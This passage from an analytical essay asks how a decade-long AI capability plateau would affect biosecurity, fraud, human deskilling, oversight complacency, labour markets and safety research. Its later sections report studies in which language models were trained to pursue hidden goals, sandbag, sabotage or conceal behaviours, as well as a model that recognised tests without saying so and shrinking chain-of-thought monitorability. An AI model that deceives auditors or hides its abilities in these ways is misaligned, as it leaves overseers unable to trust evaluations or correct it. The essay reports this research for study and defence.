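Toner's other suggestions include disease monitoring, stockpiles of protective equipment, medicines that work against many viruses, and factories that can quickly scale up vaccine production. Toner, who is not a biosecurity expert, offers these as a sketch. Such measures take years because new medicines need clinical trials, and factories need buildings and trained staff. Cheaper AI would do little to shorten that time. No one can update people's immunity the way a browser company updates its software, by sending a fix to most users in a week.

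The argument that biology favours attackers is that a single success could be catastrophic, even if attacks are rare. But most defences against biological attacks also work against natural outbreaks, so they are worth having even if no attack ever comes. A plateau would give governments time to build them. The danger would be greatest in the plateau's first years, after open-weight models had caught up and before the defences were ready.

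### Fraud and fake media

Falling prices increase fraud more directly than any other misuse. A scam is profitable if the chance that a target falls for it, multiplied by the gain from a victim, is greater than the cost of an attempt. Suppose a victim is worth $2,000. If a tailored approach costs $5, the scammer needs one victim in every 400 attempts to break even. At five cents, one in 40,000 is enough. The scammer can then profit from targeting people who would once have been a waste of money, even if the messages are no more convincing.

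Bernardi and colleagues cite research from 2024 that found language models about as persuasive as people. Because the models are already convincing enough for fraud, a halt in progress after that point would do little to reduce it.

Attackers can always find new people to target, so defenders cannot eliminate human mistakes the way they might eliminate the flaws in a program. But they can change procedures so that a mistake does less harm. For example, a bank is safer if it confirms large transfers by calling the number it already has on file, even if a caller's fake voice is realistic. Defenders can also use AI. Mythos Preview helped one bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after an attacker took over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls.

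Elections are harder to protect, since no one approves a voter's beliefs before they take effect. To counter fake election media, Bernardi and colleagues suggest making interference a crime, requiring proof that new social media accounts belong to people, and recording a photograph's history from the moment someone takes it. The last resort is to rerun the vote, as Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia have done after disputed or faulty elections.

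A plateau might make fakes easier to detect, because they would stop getting better, but people could still alter open-weight models to get past the detectors. Detection does little about the "liar's dividend", in which politicians dismiss real evidence as fake because people know how easy faking is. That problem grows as more people learn what AI can do, even if the AI never improves. Records of a photograph's history help more with this problem, because people can use them to help prove that a photograph is real.

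### What to build, and how soon

The table lists the main work in each domain and what holds it back. The last column gives a judgement about who would have the advantage after ten years at constant capability if that work gets done.

| Domain | What to build | What sets the pace | Likely advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software with regular updates | Private fixes, weekly releases, more people to check reports | Maintainers' time | Defence |
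| Old or unsupported equipment | Separate networks, money for replacement | Budgets and manufacturers | Offence, until someone replaces it |
| Cryptography | Migration to the new standards | Every connected system has to change | Defence |
| Biology | DNA screening, monitoring, stockpiles, vaccine factories | Trials, construction and agreement among suppliers | Unclear |
| Fraud | Confirmation by a second route, delays on large payments | Banks' and firms' procedures | Neither side for long |
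| Fake media | Records that prove where real images come from | Adoption by camera makers and platforms | Unclear |

Much of this work would take longer than the buffer lasts. If open-weight models caught up within months, a vaccine factory or a national migration started when progress stopped would be ready years after attackers had the capability. So governments would do best to start the slowest projects first, before anyone can be sure that a plateau has begun.

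Money also has to go where the shortage is. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announces a fund of $35 million in credits for its models to help secure open-source software, after direct donations of $4 million. Credits can pay for more scans and draft fixes, but not for the salary of someone to check them.

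## What do people lose as they hand over more work?

Many defences against accidents and misuse depend on people who can check what an AI has done. As those people hand over more of their work, they may lose the skill to do it themselves and the habit of checking. They may also lose influence if employers and governments come to need them less. All three losses could happen without better AI, so they could continue while capability stands still. Experiments give some support to the worries about skill and checking, but the worry about influence is still mostly theoretical.

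### Colonoscopy with and without AI

Deskilling is losing a skill, or never acquiring it, because a machine does the work. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that began using an AI tool at the end of 2021 to spot growths. The tool was on only some days, so doctors still did some examinations without it.

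In the three months before the AI tool arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they did so in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without AI. The 19 doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience.

After the clinics introduced AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found adenomas fell from 28.4% to about 24%, counting examinations both with and without the tool. In those later months, the rate with AI was 25.3%, three percentage points higher than without it. A comparison limited to that period would therefore miss the overall decline. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomised trials may have overstated the benefit of such tools because the doctors working without AI had already become worse at finding adenomas.

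The study cannot establish that AI caused the fall. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), thinks the extra workload may have caused the fall. The two clinics with the highest rates at the start also had the largest falls, so their earlier results may have been partly luck. But the later patients included more men, in whom doctors usually find more adenomas, and the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex.

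A newer trial in Norway found no deskilling. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial counted polyps at least 5 mm across instead of adenomas, so the rows of the table can be compared only by the changes within each row.

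| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Later, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Deskilling may therefore fade once people work unaided for a while. That is reassuring for hospitals that give up AI, but few would do so in a plateau. A more likely problem is a sudden outage, which would leave doctors working unaided soon after using AI, like those in Poland. The Norwegian trial is also weak evidence about doctors who rely on AI, because its experienced doctors gained nothing from the tool. Its less experienced doctors were still learning their job, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

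Some evidence even suggests that AI helps beginners. In a study of six doctors, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that those who had trained with AI later did better on measures of quality. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. Deskilling among experienced doctors is plausible, but a single study with a serious rival explanation isn't enough to establish it.

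### Learning with an assistant

The evidence is stronger for people learning something new. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a code library that was new to them. A randomly chosen half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz without AI.

The group with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The assistant did not make people significantly faster on average. The gap in scores was widest on debugging, or finding what is wrong with a piece of code, which is a skill people need to supervise an AI programmer.

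Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of everyone's screen and found six ways of using the assistant. People who asked it for explanations, or made an effort to understand the code it wrote, averaged 65% to 86% on the quiz, depending on the approach. Those who left the thinking to the assistant averaged 24% to 39%. But people chose their own approach, so the more curious ones might have learned more anyway. And a quiz taken straight after the task can't measure what people remember a year later.

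People may lose more skill as AI gets cheaper, even if the models never improve. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with help available on request, then alone again. They asked for help more often when it cost less, and those who had asked for it did worse once it was gone. If the same happens at work, falling prices would lead people to practise less.

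Tests without AI might protect people's skills. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming site that does not enforce any limit on AI, from 2018 to 2025. Signs of AI use were associated with slower growth in skill among most users, but not among those who had qualified for elite contests that ban AI. The researchers think this is because the contests admit people who use AI to add to their practice and exclude people who use it as a substitute.

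Losing skills would matter more if AI stopped improving than if it improved rapidly. If models kept improving, people might stop needing a skill before anyone noticed they had lost it. A model that doesn't improve will make much the same mistakes in its tenth year as in its first, so someone will still need the skills to catch them.

### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

A person can keep a skill and still fail to use it. One cause is automation complacency, the tendency to watch a machine less closely because it is usually right. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopies with AI, and another in which doctors became worse at finding breast cancer on scans when they expected AI to help.

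Coding agents offer a way to measure this on a large scale, because many ask for permission before they run a command. People who use Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the requests are harmless, so that figure proves little by itself, and Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers in which one request was for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

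Anthropic published these figures to promote an automatic replacement for such requests. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had less at stake than real users. Still, low stakes alone would not explain why they caught fewer dangerous commands as the session went on. Real users do seem to pay attention to bigger questions, since they reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents before it starts work.

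Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people who have used it 750 times do so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupt it more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic attributes this to beginners checking each step in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

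That could be a better way to supervise an agent, but the figures aren't enough to show that it is. People made about a third of interruptions to supply missing technical context or corrections, and 17% because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. A rise in interruptions could just mean that people had become less patient. Stepping in also comes too late if the harm is already done. Anthropic classed only 0.8% of agents' actions as irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 actions in its sample of about a million.

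People were also giving agents more freedom for reasons that had little to do with better models. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest turns (the top 0.1%) nearly doubled in length, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The rise was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out, and Anthropic concludes that the models could already handle more autonomy than people gave them. If so, autonomy could keep growing for years after capability stopped improving. These sessions were unusual, though, as the median turn lasted about 45 seconds.

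### Ten years with the same tool

After a decade with an unchanged model, people might have good reason to check it less. Someone who has checked n results and found no errors can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/n, provided conditions stay the same. After 3,000 correct results, that limit is about one in a thousand. In a plateau, this evidence could build up for years, because there would be no new model every six months to restart the count.

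The calculation works only if someone checked those 3,000 results. A manager who approved them without looking knows only that no disaster followed. When people check less, they also find fewer errors, so the tool seems to be improving and checking even less seems safe. Firms that never tested their spreadsheets made a similar mistake. A good record on small tasks is also weak evidence about large ones, but people may hand those over anyway once they trust the tool.

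The number of errors that get past a reviewer is proportional to

e(1 − d)

where e is the AI's error rate and d is the share of errors the reviewer catches. When models improve, a fall in e can make up for a fall in d. In a plateau e changes much less. If reviewers catch 90% of errors at first and 60% after some years, four times as many get through. If they catch 17% at first and 5% later, as in Anthropic's experiment, the increase is only about 14%. Vigilance is therefore most worth protecting where people are still good at checking, such as in a hospital with a careful second reader.

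A firm can measure d by planting a few errors, as Anthropic did, and counting how many its staff catch. Without such a test, few managers would learn that d had fallen.

### When institutions need people less

The third loss concerns whole societies. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of their future without any AI rebelling or seizing power. Their argument has six steps:

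1. Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep these systems on their side partly through deliberate acts, such as voting or boycotting a company, and partly because the systems can't run without human work and thought.
3. If AI takes over that work and thought, people lose some of their hold on the systems.
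4. Where a system already rewards things that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect each other, so a loss of influence in one can spread to the rest.
6. If this goes far enough, people can no longer command resources or affect what happens, and may even struggle to survive.

Firms have to please customers, and most customers have money because someone pays them to work. If AI does the work, less of the money goes to workers, and firms have less reason to make what workers want. Competition pushes firms to hand over more work to AI, because those that insist on human oversight may lose business to those that don't. People also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which Kulveit and colleagues call anticipatory disinvestment.

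Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI profits to one funded by oil, which has less need to care what its citizens think. Soldiers and police officers can also refuse orders, and a government that replaced them with machines would no longer have to worry about refusal.

Culture has also depended on people, so an idea that badly harmed the community that held it tended to die out with that community. If AI systems wrote, recommended and repeated most of what people read, harmful ideas could spread without that limit.

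Kulveit and colleagues doubt that a healthy system would correct a failing one. They argue that if a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, for example, people would depend on a government that no longer needed them.

### How much of this requires better AI?

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, observes that they assume uninterrupted technological progress, which would not hold in a plateau. Kulveit and colleagues expect machines to become better than people at almost everything, and the worst outcomes they describe depend on this. If models stopped improving, there would still be plenty of work that only people could do, including most physical work.

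Workers currently receive 52.8% of American business income, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. If owners kept all the savings from automation and displaced workers found no other paid work, a rough calculation puts workers' share at about 48% if firms automated only the tasks that Arnon expects to be worthwhile (23% of the 40% of work that AI could do), and about 32% if they automated the whole 40%. Newer models can probably do more than Arnon assumed, but people who earned about a third of all business income could still strike, and governments would still want their taxes.

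Other parts of the argument hold up better if AI capability stops improving. Anticipatory disinvestment depends on what people expect AI to do, so students might keep avoiding a profession for years after progress stops. AI companions and AI-written media could also spread much further with today's models. A government can already use AI to read far more of its citizens' messages than its officials could, though it would still need people to make arrests.

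Kulveit and colleagues argue that elections work partly because governments need their citizens for other things. This is their reply to the common objection that people would still have the vote. The comparison with oil states supports their argument only partly. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and remained one, so strong institutions can survive when a government comes to depend less on taxpayers.

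Another objection is that earlier machines took over a great deal of work and most people ended up better off. Kulveit and colleagues reply that those machines did narrow tasks, which left people free to move to harder ones, whereas AI may take over the harder ones too. That reply is much weaker in a plateau, because the range of tasks AI can do would stop growing. Workers would have time to find out which jobs AI couldn't do, and voters would have time to respond.

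This argument suggests that many people could lose bargaining power at work and some of their influence over governments during a ten-year plateau. The permanent loss of human control that Kulveit and colleagues fear would require more capable AI.

### The labour market in 2026

A fall in workers' share of income might be one sign that AI was already weakening their position. Kulveit and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that this share had stayed around 60% of the American economy for over a century. The official measure for businesses is now well below that. A different measure, pay and benefits as a share of the whole economy's income, was 49.6% in the third quarter of 2026. That puts 2026 on course to be the first year below half since 1929, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026).

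AI can't have caused most of the decline in labor's share of US national income. *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports a speech in which Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve dated the start of the decline to 2001, more than twenty years before ChatGPT. AI may have added to the latest part of the decline, but the totals don't distinguish its effect from those of older causes.

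Figures on individual jobs are more informative. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used payroll records of millions of American workers up to June 2026 and found no sign that AI was destroying jobs across the economy. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment had fallen about 11% since November 2022 in the occupations most exposed to AI, while it had grown about 10% in less exposed occupations. Employment in the exposed group was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace, compared with 15% lower a year earlier. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

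The gap came mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, not from dismissals. It was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks, while employment was flat or rising in those where they use it mainly as an aid.

The Economic Innovation Group's *Looking for the Ladder*, a response to the first version of these results, blames the sharp rise in interest rates that began in 2022. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked, and that it remains when they account for how sensitive each job is to interest rates. They concede that the gap shrinks when they account for education, that some of it appeared before generative AI came into wide use, and that national surveys show a smaller gap than their payroll data. They don't claim to have shown that AI is the cause.

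Evidence from Europe is similarly mixed. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) concludes that nobody can yet determine AI's total effect on jobs. It reports an apparent slowdown in young people's employment but adds that some firms blame AI for redundancies they would have made anyway. Genre and Parpais found that French firms expected AI to reduce employment moderately over the next three years, based on a central bank survey of about 7,000 of them. An Irish government report, quoted by Gizmodo, found that employers there had adjusted to AI mainly by changing whom they hired, as in the United States.

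### Who trains the beginners?

Slow change is easier on people who already have jobs. Suppose careers last 40 years and an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every stage. If employers stopped hiring, it would shrink by a quarter in ten years without any dismissals. The number of American bookkeeping clerks also fell gradually over decades. But after ten years without hiring, nobody in the hypothetical occupation would have less than ten years' experience.

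A smaller cut in hiring would be much harder to notice. If employers took on 19% fewer beginners every year for ten years, the occupation would shrink by less than 5%, which a manager could easily mistake for an ordinary slow decade. The shortage of senior people would come ten or twenty years later, when the beginners who were never hired would have been ready for senior roles.

Each firm may have good reasons to hire fewer beginners. Junior jobs often consist of routine research, analysis and writing that AI can now largely do, according to a policy brief from Stanford's SIEPR. Suppose a trainee costs £40,000 a year and does routine work worth £35,000. The firm is paying £5,000 a year to train a future expert. If AI can do the same work for £2,000, the net cost of training rises to £38,000. A competitor can also hire the expert afterwards without paying for the training, so every firm would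 prefer to leave it to others. As AI gets cheaper during a plateau, more firms will face this choice.

Employers would still need experts. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment had grown among experienced workers in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge, which people pick up through practice and mentoring. It had fallen among young workers in occupations that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures. If those young people never get a first job, many will never gain the experience employers want.

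Most of the data that governments and AI companies collect would miss a loss of skills. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) calls this problem the "stock–formation gap". Records of AI use show a lot about how people apply the skills they already have, but very little about whether beginners are acquiring them. Experiments can measure learning, but only in small groups. The paper argues that nobody is in a good position to detect large-scale erosion of skills by AI, but it doesn't claim that this is already happening.

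For most of a ten-year plateau, work could look fine even if newer workers were less skilled, because most of the people checking it would have learned their trade before AI. If careers last 40 years, those people would still make up at least three quarters of the workforce at the end. Hospitals and firms could detect a loss of skill sooner by having early-career staff take tests without AI and comparing each year's intake with the last. A plateau would make that comparison easier because the tools would change much less from one intake to the next.

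## What could safety research and testing gain from models that stand still?

Safety researchers keep having to test new models. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on tests of more than 30 frontier systems in two years. Each result describes only the model tested, and it starts to go out of date when the next model appears. In a plateau, researchers could test the same models for years while people used them, and learn which tests predict real failures. Experiments suggest that more time and access would help, though not reliably, and the work would need funding.

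### Counting failures for years

If models stood still, researchers could compare a fixed model's test results with what happens outside the laboratory as millions of people go on using it. They can already keep an old model to study, but they lack one that stays in such wide use.

Suppose a hospital checks 1,000 AI-written notes a month, and one note in a thousand contains a dangerous mistake. In six months the hospital would find about six mistakes. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.4 to 2.2 per thousand. If the hospital then switched to a new model, it would have to start counting again. After ten years with one model, it would have found about 120 mistakes, enough to put the rate between 0.8 and 1.2 per thousand. That figure would apply only to the hospital's notes, since the same model might fail far more often when drafting contracts.

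Such records could also show which tests are worth running. If fifty firms use one model in different ways, researchers can score each firm's setup on a test and later count how often that setup fails. If the scores are similar for setups that fail often and setups that rarely fail, the test isn't much use. A plateau would be less helpful for learning whether a test can rank models, because researchers would have fewer new models to compare.

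UK AISI interviewed 25 experts on how people oversee AI. Its paper *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* reports several disagreements among them that years of field records might settle. The experts disagreed on whether scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave reveal much about its behaviour in real use, and on whether a model that has learned to be honest in training will stay honest elsewhere. Frontier models increasingly recognise tests and adjust their behaviour, so a model could look safer in the laboratory than it is. Comparing the same model's test results with its field records would show how large the difference is.

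### Safety cases that improve with experience

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For an agent that handles a shop's refunds, the argument might start from an estimate that the agent attempts a wrong refund once in 10,000 tasks. If the agent handles a million tasks a year and a monitor blocks 90% of the wrong refunds, about ten will get through each year, which the shop can afford.

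A year later, the shop can check the argument against its records. Suppose the monitor blocked 90 attempts and 40 got through. The agent made 130 attempts, not 100, and the monitor caught only 69% of them. The shop can correct both figures and, if the model stays the same, test the corrections in the second year. A new model could change both figures at once. The shop would still have to inspect a random sample of refunds, because its records leave out mistakes that nobody noticed.

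Experience is much weaker evidence in a safety case about catastrophes. If the chance of a catastrophe is p each year, the chance of ten years without one is (1 − p)¹⁰. That is 5% when p is about 26%, so a decade without a catastrophe rules out only yearly risks above about 26% with 95% confidence. For rare, severe harms, a safety case has to rely on tests, monitoring and some understanding of how the model works.

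### Do time and access help auditors?

One way to find out is an auditing game, in which one group secretly trains a fault into a model and another group tries to find it. In 2025, Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and keep it secret, then asked teams of researchers to find the goal. People can play the same game only once, because afterwards they know the answer.

An AI agent can start afresh on every attempt. In Anthropic's *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent attempted the same challenge with a chat interface and tools for searching the training data and examining the model's internals. It found the goal in 13% of attempts. When many agents worked in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%, although Anthropic had also used this game to develop the agent, which may have inflated the result. The data search and the internal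 tools were key to success. Outsiders who study an open-weight model usually get its parameters but not its training data, so even in a plateau they usually couldn't search that data.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder game that AISI ran. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test. A team of three or four auditors received five models and had to say which ones were sandbagging. They had 160 person-hours to read the models' answers, try different prompts and examine the models' internals. They judged only one model correctly and wrongly identified all three of the models that weren't sandbagging as sandbaggers.

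The auditors then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, and judged two of the five correctly. Training on a single correct example restored the full ability of every sandbagging model, but it sometimes improved innocent models too, so the auditors could not always tell the two kinds apart. After the game, both teams tried more methods together and found no strong evidence that these would have won the game. Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging is easier than detecting it, which is useful to a tester who mainly wants to know what a model can do.

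Auditors did far better against models that didn't try to hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts of conversations with each model, and a researcher then identified all five correctly within two hours. On its own, the automated auditor exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had flagged damning transcripts from the other two, but averaging thousands of scores hid that evidence.

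Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran the largest comparison of methods for finding hidden behaviours in models, *AuditBench*. They trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and to deny it. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, more than 11,000 investigations in all. With ordinary chat, it identified the behaviour 35.5% of the time. The best tool, in which a second AI wrote many varied passages for the model to continue, raised that to 58.0%. Tools for examining the model's internals helped less, and one meant to make models more honest lowered the rate to 22.3%.

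| Experiment | What the auditors looked for | Access | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, one agent | One model's hidden goal | Chat, training data, internals | 13% of attempts |
| Anthropic, many agents | The same | The same | 42% of attempts |
| AISI, first phase | Sandbagging models among five | Answers, prompts, internals | 1 of 5 |
| AISI, second phase | The same | Also training the models | 2 of 5 |
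| Treutlein and colleagues | Open saboteurs among five models | Transcripts and scores | 5 of 5 |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, chat only | Hidden behaviours in 56 models | Chat | 35.5% of attempts |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, best tool | The same | Chat and varied passages | 58.0% of attempts |

The tasks differ too much to rank the methods across experiments. But within each experiment, better tools or repeated attempts usually helped. The results also suggest that how well a model hides matters more than how many hours auditors spend.

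In all these games, researchers implanted the fault, and real faults may look different. A plateau could provide better test cases, because over ten years people would discover unexpected behaviour in widely used models. Researchers could then go back to the same models and check which auditing methods would have found that behaviour earlier.

### How much of a model can researchers explain?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a model's internal calculations produce its behaviour. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and changes them step by step until it produces the next word. Researchers often train a second, simpler network to break the activations down into "features", each of which ideally stands for one idea, such as explosives or flattery. They can then strengthen or remove a feature and see whether the model behaves differently.

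In their review of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) conclude that current methods explain only a fraction of what models do. A second network that reproduces the original model's activations can also mislead researchers, because it may do so by a different route and so contain features that the original lacks. Barez and colleagues also find that a claim many researchers assume, that understanding models makes them safer, is largely untested.

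Partial coverage limits what a clean result can prove. Suppose auditors think there is a probability p that a model contains a dangerous mechanism, and they examine a share c of its calculations. If the mechanism could equally well be anywhere, and they would recognise it if they saw it, the probability that it exists after they find nothing is

p(1 − c) / (1 − pc)

With p at 10% and c at 30%, the probability falls only to about 7%. If researchers could examine 90%, it would fall to about 1%. Nobody can yet measure c for a real model, so these figures only illustrate why long study of one model could be worthwhile. On a plateau, c could grow from year to year, whereas today a new model may wipe out most of it.

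Companies already use interpretability on the models they sell. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that trains one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another copy to rebuild the activation from the description. An accurate reconstruction suggests that the description contains real information about the activation. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, its researchers used this method to find cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. Because the training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than truthful description, the researchers checked their examples with other methods. In an auditing test, agents with this tool could succeed without seeing the model's training data, which would make it valuable to outsiders.

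Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly at fully understanding neural networks, but it now prefers work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason is that recent incidents have left people asking what a model was "thinking" when it misbehaved. The effort to fully understand networks would have a better chance in a plateau, because an explanation that took five years to complete would still describe a model in use.

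Some researchers think full understanding is closer than it looks. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that neurons, the basic units of a network, are mostly simple enough to describe briefly and predict. Cammarata goes further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* and thinks researchers can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of parameters, though he calls the idea a working hypothesis. Both works come from Goodfire, a company that builds interpretability tools. Knowing what each neuron does would also not explain how billions of them together produce a decision.

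Cammarata's argument does show the value of returning to an old model. Studying InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, convinced many researchers that networks pack unrelated ideas into the same neurons. When Cammarata went back to it years later, he concluded that flaws in its design and weak tools had caused most of the confusion. Researchers also took years to correct an explanation of small networks that learn a type of algebra. One group published it in 2023, another offered a rival in 2024, and a third showed in 2025 that both were incomplete. Frontier models do not stay in use long enough for researchers to complete two rounds of correction like these.

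### The drift towards models that are harder to oversee

People can oversee a reasoning model partly by reading its chain of thought, the text it writes while working on a problem. A model's monitorability is how well overseers can tell what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), published by AISI in December 2026, found that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening in newer models, some faster than the institute had expected.

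Developers see the same trend. Lindsey writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this ability to better pre-training and some changes in model design. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can make a model better at controlling what its written reasoning shows. OpenAI calls monitorability a core pillar of its safety cases, so any loss of it weakens the company's argument that its systems are safe.

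A plateau would probably halt most of this drift, because much of it comes from the same advances that make models more capable. It would not reverse the drift, so overseers would spend the decade with models about as hard to monitor as the last ones built before progress stopped. They would be better off if the plateau began earlier. They would at least have time to study their monitoring tools. UK AISI's *The monitorability of frontier AI systems* (2026) notes that many monitoring techniques are new and that nobody understands their limits well.

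Some of the drift could continue even if capability stands still. Every token of written reasoning takes computing power, which costs money, so a company that competes on price might prefer a design that reasons inside the model instead. UK AISI warns that such designs would remove one of the strongest sources of oversight, though the experts it interviewed disagreed on whether these designs will become dominant. A plateau could also work against this drift, because a hospital or bank choosing among equally capable models could pick the one that was easiest to monitor without giving up performance.

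### A fixed model in changing surroundings

Test results from the first year of a plateau could be wrong by the fifth, because better tools and more computing would keep adding to what a fixed model can do. Developers may not find the best way to use their own model before release. Goemans and colleagues mention a Chinese state-sponsored group that built a complex system around Claude Code in 2025 to misuse it. The paper recommends that developers keep monitoring models after release and work with outside testers to find out what else the models can do.

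Testers would also have to deal with many versions. If four suppliers each kept five versions in use, and customers combined them with ten common sets of tools, there would be 200 combinations. A failure rate measured for one might not apply to the others. Testers could reuse some results, but would need experiments to learn which.

Ten years of published research on a fixed model would also help attackers. Barez and colleagues warn that if researchers publish how a model refuses dangerous requests, someone with access to the model could write requests that avoid triggering the refusal. Such a discovery could stay useful to attackers for years in a plateau, particularly against open-weight models, whereas today the next model may make it useless. Researchers would therefore have more reason to tell developers before publishing.

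Researchers also can't be sure how much of the knowledge would still apply after a change of design. Sheshadri and colleagues found that results transferred poorly even between models built from the same original. The best tool succeeded more than 80% of the time on models that had learned a behaviour from documents describing it. It helped much less on models that had learned from examples of the behaviour, and the benefit largely disappeared when those models had also been trained more strongly to conceal it.

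Researchers developed most interpretability methods around the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Barez and colleagues report that researchers have adapted some of these methods to other designs, with varying success. General lessons, such as how to test an explanation or measure an auditor's success, would probably stay useful longer than a map of one model's features.

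### Who would pay for it?

A plateau might leave AI companies with less money for safety research. The Government Office for Science expects AI to bring minimal economic gains in Slow Burn and modest ones in Open Frontier, its two scenarios with slow progress. If investors had counted on much more, companies would have to cut costs, and research that brings in no revenue would be an obvious place to start. But companies would also feel less pressure to rush. In the fastest of the office's five scenarios, developers neglect safety because they are racing each other.

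Funding for safety research now comes from few sources. Anthropic, OpenAI, Goodfire and AISI carried out most of the auditing, monitoring and interpretability work described here, so a fall in AI revenue could reduce funding for much of the field at once. Academic researchers often have to work on models well behind the frontier. Once open-weight models caught up, universities could take over some of the work because they could examine a model as good as the best ones.

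Computing would become less of an obstacle. Barez and colleagues note that one detailed method already takes thousands of hours on specialised chips for a model with nine billion parameters, far smaller than frontier models. If hardware costs fell 30% a year, a computing bill of $1 million for a study today would fall to about $28,000 after ten years. Salaries would not fall like that, and the experiments with auditors suggest that skilled people are still necessary.

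Whether anyone pays depends largely on who benefits.

| Work | What a plateau would add | Who has a reason to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rates for one firm's use | Years of records on one model | The firm, if failures cost it money |
| Comparing tests with failures across firms | Enough cases to find out which tests work | No single firm, since all would benefit |
| Audits for hidden behaviour | Repeated searches and better methods | Developers and governments |
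| A full account of one model's internals | Time to finish and correct it | Mostly governments and charities |

*Flying blind into the AI age* (Osborne and Barez, 2026) calls for better tools to measure the safety of advanced AI. That need falls largely in the second row of the table, where the incentive to pay is weak. Firms would also have to share records of their own failures, which they have good reasons to keep private. Most firms did not test their own spreadsheets properly even after decades with stable software, so few are likely to share such records unprompted.

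## Would law, standards and insurance catch up?

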